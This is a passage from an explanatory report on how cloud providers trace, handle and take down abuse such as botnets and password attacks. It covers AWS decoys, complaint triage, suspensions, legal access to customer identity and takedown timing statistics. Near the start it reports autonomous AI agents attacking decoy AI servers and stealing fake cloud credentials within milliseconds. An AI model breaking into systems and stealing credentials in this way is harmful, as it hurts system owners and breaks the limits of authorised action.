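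MadPot has grown a great deal since then. In its account of an October 2025 campaign, AWS said MadPot recorded 750 million interactions a day. The latest figure is nearly 2 billion a day from tens of thousands of sensors, according to Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*. AWS may have added decoys or changed what it counts, so the increase doesn't mean that attacks have grown twentyfold since 2023.

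Some of the newer decoys imitate AI systems, and AI agents have attacked them. Sugue describes an intruder that read the list of tools on a decoy server and used one to steal fake cloud credentials 348 milliseconds later. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, based on how quickly it understood unfamiliar tools and the timing between its actions. A flow record of the same intrusion would have included some of the timing but none of the commands.

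In another case, decoys captured requests from criminals' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests included the agents' working memory from earlier attacks, according to CJ Moses of Amazon. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence of an attacker's activity elsewhere.

### From a finding to a block

The October 2025 campaign is a good example of how AWS gets from an attack on a decoy to a C2 server:

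1. An attacker tried to exploit a flaw in Control Web Panel, a program for managing servers, on MadPot decoys. The attempts came from an address that looked like the exit of a VPN.
2. The attacker's commands told the decoys to download a script from another server. MadPot downloaded it, as a vulnerable machine would have done.
3. MadPot analysed the script and the server it came from, and found C2 software called Mythic on ports 80 and 7443 of that server.
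4. Within 30 minutes of the analysis, AWS had sent out firewall rules that blocked lookups of the server's domain and connections to its address.

The source address alone would have led to a VPN company, which might not have known who was using the address. AWS followed the malware and found the server that would have controlled the infected machines.

These firewall rules protect customers who use AWS Network Firewall and have turned on the relevant feature. The firewall also logs what it blocks, which can help a customer find an infected machine. Customers of GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, get an alert when a machine tries to contact the server, but GuardDuty doesn't block the connection.

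A firewall in the path of the traffic can check every connection, including the short ones that sampled records often miss. Once a provider knows a C2 server's address, it can use the firewall to watch for new contacts with that server. Sampling is therefore mainly a problem when the provider searches records of past traffic.

If the attacker's machines are on AWS, AWS can disconnect them. Scholl says that when a decoy detects an attack from an EC2 address, the finding goes straight to the trust and safety team. Because AWS is both the victim and the provider, nobody has to look up an abuse contact or wait for another provider to ask for the time zone.

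If another company hosts the C2 server, AWS can block the server's address while it notifies that company and the domain registrar. It did this with one botnet, whose server and domain both went offline. In the first half of 2023, AWS shared information on nearly 2,000 C2 hosts this way. It also stopped more than 1.3 million outbound botnet attacks in the first quarter.

Those figures are now more than three years old, and at least one should be treated with caution. AWS also says it worked with others to dismantle the sources of about 230,000 web-request floods, but it gives that number for both the first quarter and the first half of the year. One of the two must be wrong unless they dismantled no more sources in the second quarter.

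AWS has tested some of its blocking by comparing two fleets of decoys. Only one was protected by Sonaris, a system that combines MadPot's findings with data from Amazon's network. In September 2024, the protection reduced abuse attempts by 83%, according to AWS. This is better evidence than a count of blocked connections, because the unprotected fleet shows what would have happened without Sonaris. But the test covered attacks on machines inside AWS, and didn't measure how well AWS finds infected customers or how often it blocks legitimate traffic.

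### Microsoft, Google and independent decoys

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service for Azure customers, runs a comparable search. It applies machine learning to the samples from Azure's core routers to flag malicious traffic, and checks the IP addresses against Microsoft's threat intelligence. According to Microsoft's guide, these alerts work only for virtual machines that have their own public address or are behind a load balancer that has one. The service may therefore miss some machines that share an outbound address, which are also the hardest to trace from an abuse report.

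Azure customers can search their own flow logs too. Microsoft's analysis tool labels known malicious addresses and adds the port and a description of the threat. Google recommends its flow logs for finding which addresses have communicated and when, so a Google customer with a list of C2 addresses can run a similar search.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that run the systems, which have an interest in making them look effective. Outsiders can run their own decoys, though on a much smaller scale. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small fleet of decoys containing fake AWS credentials that raise an alert when used. Over six days, one operator used six Google Compute Engine addresses, in places including Tokyo, Singapore and Brussels, to steal credentials.

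hrbrmstr connected the addresses because each machine ran the same unusual script. Only Google can check whether they all belonged to one account. If they did, the match would be strong evidence against that account, because a mistake in one lookup would be unlikely to produce the same customer in all the others.

### When a match is innocent

A search for 192.0.2.80 finds machines that exchanged packets with it, and some of them may have done so for legitimate reasons. The address could have belonged to an ordinary business the week before, or it could be a proxy shared by thousands of websites. The provider can remove some of these matches by limiting the search to the C2 server's port and the period when the criminal held the address.

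A C2 server that also scans the internet is another source of false matches, because it sends packets to thousands of healthy machines and some reply. Google's flow logs show the direction of each packet but not which side started the connection. They omit incoming packets that a firewall blocked but can include blocked outgoing packets. A machine that keeps sending packets to a blocked C2 server is therefore much more suspicious than one that answered a single probe.

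Security researchers are harder to tell apart from victims because they contact C2 servers on purpose. AWS scans the internet for servers that resemble known C2 servers, and it runs captured malware in isolated machines to see which addresses the malware contacts. A security company doing the same on rented instances could look like a customer with a serious infection.

Companies also pay testers to attack their systems. Mythic, the C2 software used in the October 2025 campaign, was designed for these authorised tests. Both testers and criminals check for some flaws by sending a request that makes a vulnerable server contact a chosen domain, and AWS says some criminals use the same domains as legitimate security scanners. Traffic from a machine to one of these domains suggests that the machine is vulnerable, but whoever found the flaw may be working for the machine's owner.

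AWS says that Sonaris acts only when it is sufficiently sure an interaction is malicious, and that it uses models of normal behaviour to avoid blocking customers. AWS also argues that the number of signals it collects makes its threat intelligence more accurate. More signals should help AWS recognise a C2 server, but they help less in deciding why a customer contacted one. A researcher who checks the same server every hour will produce hundreds of innocent matches.

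## What the provider does once it has found the account

The abuse desk has traced the login attack to instance B in account B but doesn't yet know whether the account holder is the attacker or another victim. A warning lets an honest customer repair the machine, but it also gives a criminal time to move. Immediately shutting down the machine stops the attack in either case, but it may take an innocent company's website offline.

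AWS sends the reporter an automatic confirmation, then staff review the complaint and notify the customer. They resort to suspension only if the customer can't or won't stop the abuse. AWS doesn't promise a resolution time because cases vary in complexity, and it asks reporters not to send further complaints about the same problem while they wait.

### Sorting and checking complaints

The abuse desk also handles many other complaints. The Cybercrime Information Center counted the addresses that served malware on each network from April to June 2026. The table gives its counts for six cloud companies, along with the daily average and the count per million addresses each company announces.

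| Company | Malware addresses | Per day | Per million addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 39,910 | 439 | 614 |
| DigitalOcean | 36,271 | 399 | 11,620 |
| Amazon (two networks) | 14,585 | 160 | 60 |
| Microsoft | 10,170 | 112 | 124 |
| Alibaba (US) | 9,254 | 102 | 1,113 |
| Linode | 3,711 | 41 | 2,814 |

DigitalOcean has nearly as many malware addresses as Google on a network about a twentieth the size. A company may announce addresses that nobody is using, so the last column is only a rough guide to how often its customers cause trouble.

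Malware is also only part of an abuse desk's work. Akamai (2026), which owns Linode, counted about 14,000 abuse cases in the first half of 2025, including 993 login attacks and 352 cases of malware. The French provider OVHcloud received 3,296,689 reports between 17 February and 31 December 2024, or about 10,300 a day, according to Kieran Maynard's *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*, which transcribes the company's own figures. At five minutes each, just reading the reports would take 860 hours a day, or more than 100 people working full shifts.

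Abuse desks therefore sort complaints by type before anyone reads them closely. Akamai uses software that categorises each email and sends the customer a ticket, with a deadline that depends on the type of abuse. Its staff always handle complaints about child abuse material and trademarks by hand. Worldstream (2026), a Dutch company that rents out servers, uses simple rules to prioritise the most serious categories, such as attacks in progress. Copyright and trademark complaints made up 61% of the 8,265 notices it received in 2025, so without such rules a report of a login attack could wait behind many copyright complaints.

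Worldstream's staff then check that the reported service is really on its network, that the notice is precise enough, and that the activity is illegal or against the company's rules. Most notices fail somewhere along the way. Of the 1,525 about network abuse, such as attacks, scanning and malware, 76.8% led to no action. Worldstream doesn't give the reasons for that category separately, but it does for all the notices it turned down:

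| Main reason for taking no action | Share |
|---|---|
| The content wasn't on Worldstream's network | 34.6% |
| Too little information to identify the content or service | 25.9% |
| Too little evidence that it was illegal | 19.8% |
| It was already offline | 16.7% |
| It was neither illegal nor against the rules | 3.0% |

Three in five of these notices had gone to the wrong company or didn't identify their target well enough. Only 3% concerned something Worldstream judged acceptable. The high rejection rate therefore reflects the poor quality of the complaints more than the company's tolerance for abuse, although nobody outside Worldstream can check its account of its own decisions.

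The abuse desk also needs to check the evidence because it could be forged. A log extract is plain text, so a business that wanted a competitor offline could invent a few hundred failed logins and send them to the competitor's provider. The desk can look for the reported connection in its own flow records, but those records are sampled, so a real connection on a busy host may be missing from them.

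Reporters with a good record can save the desk some of this work. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and online platforms must give their notices priority. A company that only rents out servers has no such duty, but Worldstream counts these notices separately. It acted on them in a median of 24 hours, compared with 48 for notices overall. It received only seven trusted-flagger notices, so the difference could easily be chance.

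Trusted flaggers probably help most by filtering out bad reports. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) says the French hotline received 122,317 reports and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal. Platforms and hosts removed 97% of what it flagged, but only 64% of the intimate images published without consent. When a provider has to judge something it can't see, such as consent, even a trusted flagger's report can't always settle the case. Login attacks are easier to judge because few customers have a good reason to guess passwords on a stranger's server.

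### Telling the customer

If the complaint holds up, AWS emails the account's main contact, and its security contact if the customer has named one. For customers on its more expensive support plans, AWS also notifies the staff who look after the account. AWS asks the customer to say what they have done to stop the abuse, or why they think the complaint is wrong. A notice may set a deadline, after which AWS can act against the customer's resources or suspend the whole account. Customers can ask for more time, but AWS treats extensions as exceptional.

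This approach makes sense when an intruder has taken over the machine. The customer wants the intruder out, knows which programs should be running, and may have logs that the provider can't see. The customer may also have money at stake. Google Cloud holds customers responsible for charges that result from badly secured resources, so if an attacker uses a company's stolen credentials to start a hundred instances, the company could get the bill.

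Figures from SIDN, the Dutch domain registry, suggest that a notice is often enough. SIDN's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) says that the registry sent alerts about 3,724 domains it suspected of phishing, malware or similar abuse. It removed 413 of them (11%) because nobody else had acted promptly. But SIDN alerts the domain's holder, the hosting company and the registrar at the same time, so some of the other 89% probably belonged to criminals whose hosting company closed their accounts, rather than to honest customers who cleaned up their own sites.

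A criminal who receives the notice learns that someone has detected the attack, and roughly when. They can then delete the instance, including the malware and stolen data on its disk, and continue from another account. The provider still has its own record that account B held 203.0.113.25 at 14:07:32, which the criminal can't delete, so the notice endangers the evidence on the machine much more than the trace. The provider could copy the disk before notifying the customer, if its contract and the law allow that.

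A customer's failure to respond to an abuse notice is a useful clue. Akamai lets customers accept or contest a notice, and its system can automatically restrict the network connection of those who don't respond. This affects criminals who have abandoned an account or never read its mail, but also honest companies whose contact address belongs to someone who has left. A criminal can avoid the restriction by replying that the problem is fixed.

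### Suspending and appealing

AWS says that when it suspends something, it tries to disable only the resource responsible for the abuse. In the login attack, it would disable instance B and leave the rest of the account running. A provider can also take a milder step, such as temporarily blocking or slowing traffic, which comes first on Worldstream's list of possible measures. Blocking outgoing connections to port 22 would stop the password guessing while keeping a website on the same machine online.

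If the intruder has the account's credentials, though, they can start another instance a minute later, and the provider has to suspend more. Google can do this at four levels, which Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describe:

| What Google suspends | Usual reasons | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| A project | Abuse that the owner hasn't fixed | Everything running in the project |
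| A person's Google Cloud account | Repeated violations through their projects | Access to their cloud projects, but not to Gmail |
| A person's whole Google account | Very serious violations, or a legal requirement | Access to Google's products, including the cloud |
| A billing account | Missed payments, suspected fraud or violations | Every resource billed to it |

If Google suspends a project's only owner, it also suspends the project, so it recommends having several owners.

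Google usually warns customers before suspending them. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* says that algorithms flag suspicious projects and that the company emails the owner, who has to fix the problem. But according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms of service, the contract lets Google suspend a customer immediately in four kinds of circumstances.

A suspended customer can appeal. Google asks what caused the problem, whether it was intentional, whether someone had compromised the project, and what the customer has done about it. It also asks for the billing account's ID. The customer may need the project's logs to answer, but the suspension can lock them out of the logs.

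In the Google forum thread *Project suspended for 14+ days due to “abusive activity consistent with hijacking”*, a developer posting as kvazios blamed the suspension on a leaked key for Google's Gemini AI service. The developer deleted the key and reviewed the project's files, but every page of the cloud console led back to the appeal form. Google's FAQ has promised an answer to appeals within two business days. kvazios got a generic question in that time and was still waiting after about 40 days, while the app's users couldn't log in. Another developer in the thread got an account back but still didn't know how the intruder had got in. People whose appeals go smoothly rarely post about it, so the thread can't show how common such delays are.

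AWS partly addresses this problem by letting customers who can't repair a suspended machine ask for access to be restored, provided they promise to fix it immediately. This is sensible for hijacked businesses, but it relies on AWS correctly judging that the customer is honest.

After a suspension, police also have limited time to request the contents of the attacker's machine before the provider deletes them. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it completely about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored files much sooner.

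### When the provider gets it wrong

On 19 May 2026 Google suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs applications for other businesses and has more than three million users. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) say the suspension was incorrect and was part of an automated action against many accounts. Railway's engineers found the cause at 22:19 UTC and contacted Google at 22:22. Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

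The outage still lasted about eight hours. Google's suspension had stopped the machines and cut off their disks, and restoring the account didn't bring them back. The last disks returned at 23:54, and traffic began flowing again at 01:38. Customers' applications on Railway's own hardware or on AWS kept running, but Railway's network relied on a system at Google to find them, so they became unreachable once the network's stored routes expired. Railway accepts the blame for designing its network to depend on Google in this way.

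Railway says nobody contacted it beforehand. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Both accounts can be true of Railway only if the warning never reached it. InfoQ (2026) noted at the time that Google had given no public explanation. One of Railway's own users may have been mining, in which case Google would have correctly identified the abuse but should not have shut down everyone else.

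According to 9to5Google, Google had earlier committed to having a second person review suspensions before they took effect, at least for some customers. Either the commitment didn't cover Railway's account by 2026, or the reviewer missed the mistake. Railway was unusually well placed to complain. It had an account manager at Google and, according to TechRadar, spent eight figures a year there. It got its account back in minutes, whereas kvazios waited weeks.

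Funnull, a Chinese company, relayed traffic for scam and gambling websites through cloud addresses rented from AWS and Microsoft. The security firm Silent Push published an analysis of Funnull in October 2024, but in January 2025 its researchers found dozens of the same addresses still in use (Krebs on Security, 2025). The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on Funnull, and American victims of the scam sites reported losing over $200 million (Silent Push, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning*).

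AWS replied that it already knew about the addresses and had suspended every account it could link to them. It also complained that the researchers had never used its abuse form. That criticism is fair, but AWS would have learned little from a report of addresses it already knew about. Zach Edwards of Silent Push said AWS spoke of having caught the activity more than 1,200 times, yet apparently hadn't noticed that all the addresses served one company.

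Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering* found new Funnull addresses appearing every few weeks despite the bans. An abuse desk that handles each complaint separately will be right to close accounts like these, but it won't get rid of the customer behind them. To link the accounts, it has to look for what they share, such as a payment card, a phone number or the domains that point to their addresses. Only the provider can see most of these details.

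Acting quickly won't solve this on its own. Richard Hummel of the security company NETSCOUT told Krebs on Security that an attacker who has a machine for only an hour may already have done the damage, and then opens another account. But a provider risks little by acting quickly against an account that is an hour old, has never paid a bill and is used only for attacks, because there is hardly any honest business to interrupt. With an account like Railway's, which has years of payments and millions of people depending on it, the provider should phone the customer before acting. An abuse desk could reasonably base its waiting time on the account's age and history as well as the type of abuse.

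### Who can learn the customer's name

AWS won't tell the owner of 198.51.100.7 who holds account B. Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code, which FindLaw reproduces, limits what companies that carry or store communications for the public can voluntarily reveal. It protects the contents of communications much more strictly than customer records, which a provider may give to anyone outside government. AWS's refusal to identify customers to victims is therefore mostly its own policy, although privacy laws elsewhere may require the same.

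The section is stricter about telling the authorities. A provider can volunteer contents as well as customer records to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. The law doesn't require the provider to do so. Password guessing on a private server hardly qualifies, but the same attack on a hospital's systems might.

Except in emergencies, American investigators normally need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on the information they want. A victim can also sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena requiring the provider to identify the customer. This is expensive, so it makes sense mainly for companies with large losses.

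European rules changed shortly before the invented attack. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which covers cloud services, has applied since 18 August 2026, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026). Judicial authorities in one member state can now send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider generally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Denmark doesn't take part in the regulation.

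If the victim were a German company and the provider's European representative were in Ireland, German authorities could send an order to Ireland for the name on account B. Conventus Law explains that the Regulation requires a more serious offence for orders seeking traffic or content data than for orders seeking data that only identifies a user. Asking who had port 40112 on a shared address would probably count as identification, while asking for a list of every server the customer had contacted would not.

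The earlier routes were much slower. ComplexDiscovery cites the European Commission's average of about ten months for requests between governments, and a limit of 120 days for European Investigation Orders. Many of the records used in this trace, such as Google's flow logs, would normally have expired by then.

Authorities can also order a provider to keep data while they prepare a request for it. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* (2026), such an order lasts up to 60 days and can be extended by 30. If the provider in the invented case received one on 10 November, it would have to keep the records until 9 January.

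A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to HaystackID (2026). But Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in many countries' implementation on the first day, including in the Netherlands, where a lot of hosting companies are based. Germany's law came into force only that day, about six months after the deadline in the EU directive it implements, according to the German Federal Government's *Transmitting digital evidence more quickly* (2026). ComplexDiscovery adds that the EU and the US still hadn't settled what happens when an order conflicts with American law, which matters because AWS, Microsoft and Google are American.

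Until now, most such requests have come from authorities in the provider's own country. Worldstream received 175 orders for information in 2025, 174 of them Dutch and one Hungarian. Gandi, a French registrar and host, counted 166 requests over a year, 120 of them from French authorities. Investigators' requests, like victims' reports, can lack detail. According to Gandi's *Digital Service Act* report, only 57 of the 166 were detailed enough to show what kind of illegal content they concerned.

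### Stolen cards and false names

Under a court order, a provider can only hand over the name it has. Worldstream asks individuals for official identity documents and companies for their trade-register entry, and records bank details for both. It mostly provides whole servers, which customers tend to keep for a while. A large cloud provider opens accounts in minutes and may have little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card.

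The US government has considered requiring more. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers set up customer identification programs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the rule would mainly require providers to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could let a foreign person train an AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The proposal stems from an executive order that President Trump issued the day before he left office in January 2021.

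The rule is apparently still unfinished. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's blog post *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, which mentions events of January 2026, still describes a final rule as forthcoming and predicts that providers will get a year to comply after that. The rule doesn't yet require American cloud providers to check their customers' identity, though they can do so voluntarily.

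The Funnull case shows how a trace can fail when the provider hasn't reliably identified its customer. AWS said that whoever ran the accounts behind the addresses had obtained machines through fraud and never paid for them. It wouldn't tell Silent Push whether the fraud involved stolen cards, hijacked accounts or something else. If a card was stolen, police who rely only on the name on file may question the victim of the theft.

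The provider may also know which addresses the customer logged in from and when, and which other accounts used the same card or phone number. A login address can start a new trace at another company. If several accounts used the same card, the same person is probably behind them, and the provider can close them all together even if nobody knows who that person is.

Stricter checks would make false accounts more expensive, so criminals would probably turn more often to "account mules", people who let others use an account in their name. Criminals would also have more reason to hijack accounts whose holders passed the checks honestly. If account B was hijacked, a court order will produce the name of the real company that holds it, and the investigators will have to search the account's login records for whoever else was using it on 3 November.

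## How long reports and takedowns take

AWS doesn't promise to resolve complaints within a set time, so the owner of 198.51.100.7 has to estimate the wait from past cases. Published times range from 19 minutes to more than two years, partly because hosting companies differ a great deal and partly because researchers have timed different things.

### Which period to measure

| Period | Starts when | Ends when |
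|---|---|---|
| Detection | The abuse begins | Someone notices it |
| Reporting | Someone notices it | They send a report |
| First reply | They send the report | The provider answers |
| Takedown time | They send the report | The reported machine, site or domain goes offline |
| Return | It goes offline | The same operation is running somewhere else |

Detecting abuse can take longer than all the later steps. AWS's decoys received a request from the Volt Typhoon espionage group in August 2021, 21 months before the US government published its advisory about the group in May 2023. Password guessing is much easier to notice because the server logs every failed attempt, though someone still has to read the log.

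The time to first reply is easy to measure but often means little, because many abuse desks reply automatically. Takedown time is more useful, though a machine can go offline for reasons unrelated to the report. In the invented case, account B released 203.0.113.25 at 14:31:40 UTC, hours before the owner wrote to the provider that evening. Anyone who timed the takedown by checking whether attacks from that address had stopped would record an immediate takedown, even though the abuse desk had not yet opened the report and the attacker could be guessing passwords from another address.

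### What abuse.ch measured in 2018

In August 2018 abuse.ch began timing how long hosting companies took to act on its automatic reports about links that spread malware. It measured the time from sending each report to the malware going offline, to within about an hour. By the end of September it had sent 38,924 reports, and the mean takedown time was 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes.

Few companies were much faster than that. Of the more than 600 companies abuse.ch notified, 104 (16%) averaged under six hours and 13 (2%) under one hour. Most of the links spread a program called Emotet, which criminals sent out in daily waves of spam. A link that stays up for three days can keep infecting people long after the spam arrives, so abuse.ch wanted hosts to act within hours.

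The averages for individual companies are less reliable than the overall figure. The fastest host took 19 minutes and the slowest almost 20 days, but each of those averages came from a single site. The times also have an error of an hour, so 19 minutes can't be distinguished from a full hour. The averages for the larger companies are probably more reliable, because abuse.ch sent them many more reports. DigitalOcean took about three and a half days, OVH a little over two, and the web host GoDaddy more than six.

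### The sites that stayed online

These averages cover only the sites that had come down. They leave out sites that were still online, some after more than three months, so the mean understates how long sites stay up.

Suppose that a host receives ten reports, removes eight of the sites after one day, and ignores the other two. After 90 days, the result depends on whether those two count:

```
Only the eight that came down:       8 ÷ 8              =  1 day
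All ten, if the last two went today: (8 + 2 × 90) ÷ 10  =  18.8 days
```

The Italian host Criticalcase may be a real example. On 1 October 2018 it had 151 active malware links and a mean takedown time of 21 hours and 58 minutes. The follow-up by abuse.ch (2019) gives the same two figures for 20 January 2019. Either measurement had stopped working for this network, or no links had been taken down in 16 weeks while the company's average stayed under a day.

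Meanwhile, the overall mean had risen to 8 days, 10 hours and 24 minutes. DigitalOcean's average went from 3.6 days to 6.5, and Alibaba's from under two days to about a month. Some abuse desks may have become slower, but the mean would probably have risen anyway, because the first figures covered only about two months and couldn't include a site that took three months to come down.

There is another way to estimate how long the sites lasted, and it includes those still online. If a hotel has 100 guests and 20 new ones arrive each day, the average guest stays five days, as long as the hotel is neither filling up nor emptying. On a typical day, abuse.ch counted between 4,000 and 5,000 active malware sites and received about 300 new ones:

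```
4,000 ÷ 300  ≈  13 days
5,000 ÷ 300  ≈  17 days
```

That is well above the published mean of 8.4 days. The check is rough because the number of active sites changed over the ten months, and because a site's stay began when someone submitted it rather than when abuse.ch sent the report. But it suggests that the missing sites made a real difference to the mean.

Researchers usually handle unfinished cases with a survival curve, which shows the share of sites still online after each day. For the host with ten reports, the curve would drop to 20% after the first day and stay there. Unlike a single average, it would show both that the host is usually quick and that it ignores one report in five.

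Bayer and colleagues drew such curves for malicious links from the second quarter of 2021, comparing domain endings, registrars and hosting networks. They measured time from a link's first appearance on a public blacklist, so a host can look slow because nobody told it about the link. Their results therefore aren't directly comparable with abuse.ch's.

More recent figures often come from the companies themselves. Worldstream's median for the notices it acted on in 2025 was 48 hours, shorter than abuse.ch's three days, but a few cases that take months would hardly change a median. Worldstream's figure also covers every kind of complaint, including copyright, whereas abuse.ch reported only malware.

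### C2 servers at the large clouds

Spamhaus has the longest public record on the large clouds, though it covers C2 servers rather than malware links. In *Botnet Controllers in the Cloud* (25 April 2017), Spamhaus complained that Amazon and Google left C2 servers online for weeks despite repeated reports and reminders. Several large botnet operators had started renting cloud machines in January 2017, mostly from Amazon.

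Spamhaus had also failed to get a relevant answer from Amazon or Google. By 6 May, Amazon's abuse staff were asking it for more details, but some C2 servers were still running more than 24 hours after being reported. Google had responded by 12 May, 17 days after the public complaint, which put pressure on the companies that a victim with one report can't apply.

Eight years later, Spamhaus was more sympathetic to abuse teams. Its *Networks hosting botnet C&Cs* (2025) describes many of them as responsive but short of resources, and blames managers who won't pay for better checks on new customers. It names Amazon, Microsoft and DigitalOcean among the companies that keep appearing in Spamhaus' rankings.

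Twice a year, Spamhaus publishes two counts for the networks with the most C2 servers, one of servers it newly observed during the half-year and one of servers it calls active. The first two rows below come from its *Botnet Threat Update* for January to June 2025, the third from the edition for July to December 2025, and the last from *Botnet Threat Update* (2026).

| Half-year | Amazon, new | Amazon, active | Microsoft, new | Microsoft, active | DigitalOcean, new | DigitalOcean, active |
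|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 295 | 23 | 174 | Not in top 20 | 352 | 29 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 502 | 74 | 222 | 36 | 539 | 135 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 543 | 42 | 261 | 27 | 1,428 | 175 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 335 | 41 | 172 | 25 | 1,017 | 77 |

The number of new servers mostly reflects how easily criminals can open accounts or break into machines. Spamhaus warns that it doesn't show how quickly an abuse desk works, and recommends the active count for that. But Spamhaus noted in 2025 that a host can appear in the active count ranking even after fixing a problem, if it didn't tell Spamhaus.

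Amazon's active count fell by 43% in the second half of 2025. Arnold (2026), in the Spamhaus commentary *Botnet Spotlight*, took this and similar falls at other companies as signs of better abuse handling. In the next half-year, Amazon's active count fell only from 42 to 41, although the number of new servers fell by 38%. If the abuse desk had kept working at the same speed, the active count should have fallen further.

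### Estimating how long a C2 server lasts

The hotel calculation can give an average lifetime from these counts only if "active" means active at one moment. Arnold calls the same servers "live", so they are probably the ones still running when Spamhaus made its count. Spamhaus describes them as active "between January and June", but that can't mean every server active at some point in those months, because Amazon's figure would then be at least 335.

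On that reading, the 181 days from January to June 2026 give:

```
Amazon:        41 ÷ (335 ÷ 181)    ≈  22 days
Microsoft:     25 ÷ (172 ÷ 181)    ≈  26 days
DigitalOcean:  77 ÷ (1,017 ÷ 181)  ≈  14 days
```

The calculation assumes that new servers appear at a constant rate and that about as many disappear as arrive. At DigitalOcean, more disappeared than arrived, and the number of active C2 servers fell by more than half. If new servers also appeared less often towards June, its C2 servers lasted longer than 14 days on average.

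Repeating the calculation for the earlier half-years shows that the estimates are unstable. Amazon's ranges from 14 to 27 days, Microsoft's from 19 to 29, and DigitalOcean's from 14 to 45. DigitalOcean appeared to be the slowest of the three in late 2025 and the fastest six months later. The figures suggest that the average was weeks rather than hours, but they aren't reliable enough to rank the companies.

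They also don't isolate the effect of the abuse desk. Stark Industries is a hosting company that, according to Spamhaus, many believe is run by Russian-affiliated attackers for their own use. Spamhaus found 931 new C2 servers there in the first half of 2026, but the company isn't in the top 20 for active C2 servers, where the lowest entries have 14. The same calculation would give its C2 servers an average life of less than three days. A fast abuse desk is an unlikely explanation at such a host. Its customers probably moved their servers often, or Spamhaus counts such networks differently.

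An average of weeks doesn't mean that a typical report takes weeks, either. If 90% of Amazon's C2 servers lasted five days and the other 10% lasted 175, the mean would still be 22:

```
0.9 × 5  +  0.1 × 175  =  22 days
```

If the active count is a snapshot, at least 294 (88%) of the 335 servers that Spamhaus newly observed at Amazon were gone when it was taken. A victim can probably expect most C2 servers to disappear fairly soon and a few to stay up for a very long time.

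### Whether slow hosts attract criminals

*The Role of Hosting Providers in Fighting Command and Control Infrastructure* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Gañán and colleagues, 2017) tested whether criminals who want their C2 servers to last choose hosts that ignore complaints. It drew on seven years of data on botnets used to attack banks and their customers, and compared 11,544 C2 domains from 26 malware families with a list of 45,358 hosting companies.

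They first tried to predict the number of C2 domains at each company from its size, measured by its addresses, its websites and how many of those websites shared an address. Size alone explained about 71% of the variation between companies. Each country's rule of law explained another 1%, and takedown speed explained 1% more. The researchers concluded that attackers have little or no preference for hosts that are slow to take domains down, and mostly end up wherever there are many machines.

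That 1% makes speed look less important than it may be. Company sizes vary so much, from a single address to many thousands, that they would account for most of the variation almost regardless of what else mattered. The model also estimates the effect of speed itself, with a coefficient of 0.003 for each extra day that C2 domains stay up on average. For two otherwise similar companies whose averages differ by 100 days, that gives:

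```
e^(0.003 × 100)  ≈  1.35
```

The slower company would have about 35% more C2 domains, which is noticeable but small for such a slow response. The study can't show that the slow response caused the difference.

The way criminals got their servers may explain why they weren't choosier about providers. The researchers knew the type of hosting for only a minority of C2 domains, but most of those were on compromised machines. An intruder takes whatever machine is vulnerable and can't choose a provider that is slow to act on abuse reports. Criminals who sign up under false names can choose, so the result might be different for them. Spamhaus found that most of the C2 servers it listed from 2017 to 2019 came from such sign-ups.

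Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also drew survival curves for the ten companies with the most C2 domains. At Main Hosting Servers, more than 95% of the domains were gone after about 60 days, but the last few took over a year to disappear. HostDime got rid of 95% in about the same time and had none left after four months. At Northern Telecom and eNom, some domains stayed up for more than two years.

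The average lifetime showed no clear trend from 2009 to 2016, so the industry apparently wasn't getting faster. The researchers timed each domain from its first sighting to its last, which includes the time before anyone complained. They admit that such sightings are noisy. A domain could also disappear because the criminal had finished with it, so these lifetimes, like those estimated from Spamhaus' counts, don't measure only how long takedowns took.

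### A botnet shut down in three days

AWS published one case from 2023 with a time for each step. Its decoys led it to a botnet that was launching 15 to 20 flood attacks an hour, at about 800 million packets a second. AWS used the malware's behaviour to work out the addresses of the command-and-control (C2) servers and blocked them on its own network. Its software then notified the hosting company and the domain registrar.

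The hosting company took the servers offline in less than 48 hours, and the registrar removed the domain in less than 72. Losing the domain made it hard for the operator to move to a new server. AWS says the attacks stopped. The infected machines still had the malware, but nobody could easily send them commands.

Even with this quick response, the botnet could have launched between 720 and 960 attacks in the 48 hours before the servers went offline, if it kept up its pace. AWS's customers had some protection during that time because machines on its network could no longer receive orders from the C2 servers and join in, but other companies' infected machines still could.

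AWS chose this case to show how well its decoys work, and it gives no times for the nearly 2,000 C2 hosts it reported in the first half of 2023. Its reports probably also get more attention than most, because they come from one of the largest networks in the world and the evidence includes the malware itself. A hosting company has less reason to act quickly when an unknown sender provides only a few log lines.

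### Operations that police plan for months

When police want to shut down a whole botnet, they may leave its servers running while they investigate, because an early takedown would warn the operator and remove a source of evidence. The takedown itself can then be very quick, which makes these operations look faster than they are.

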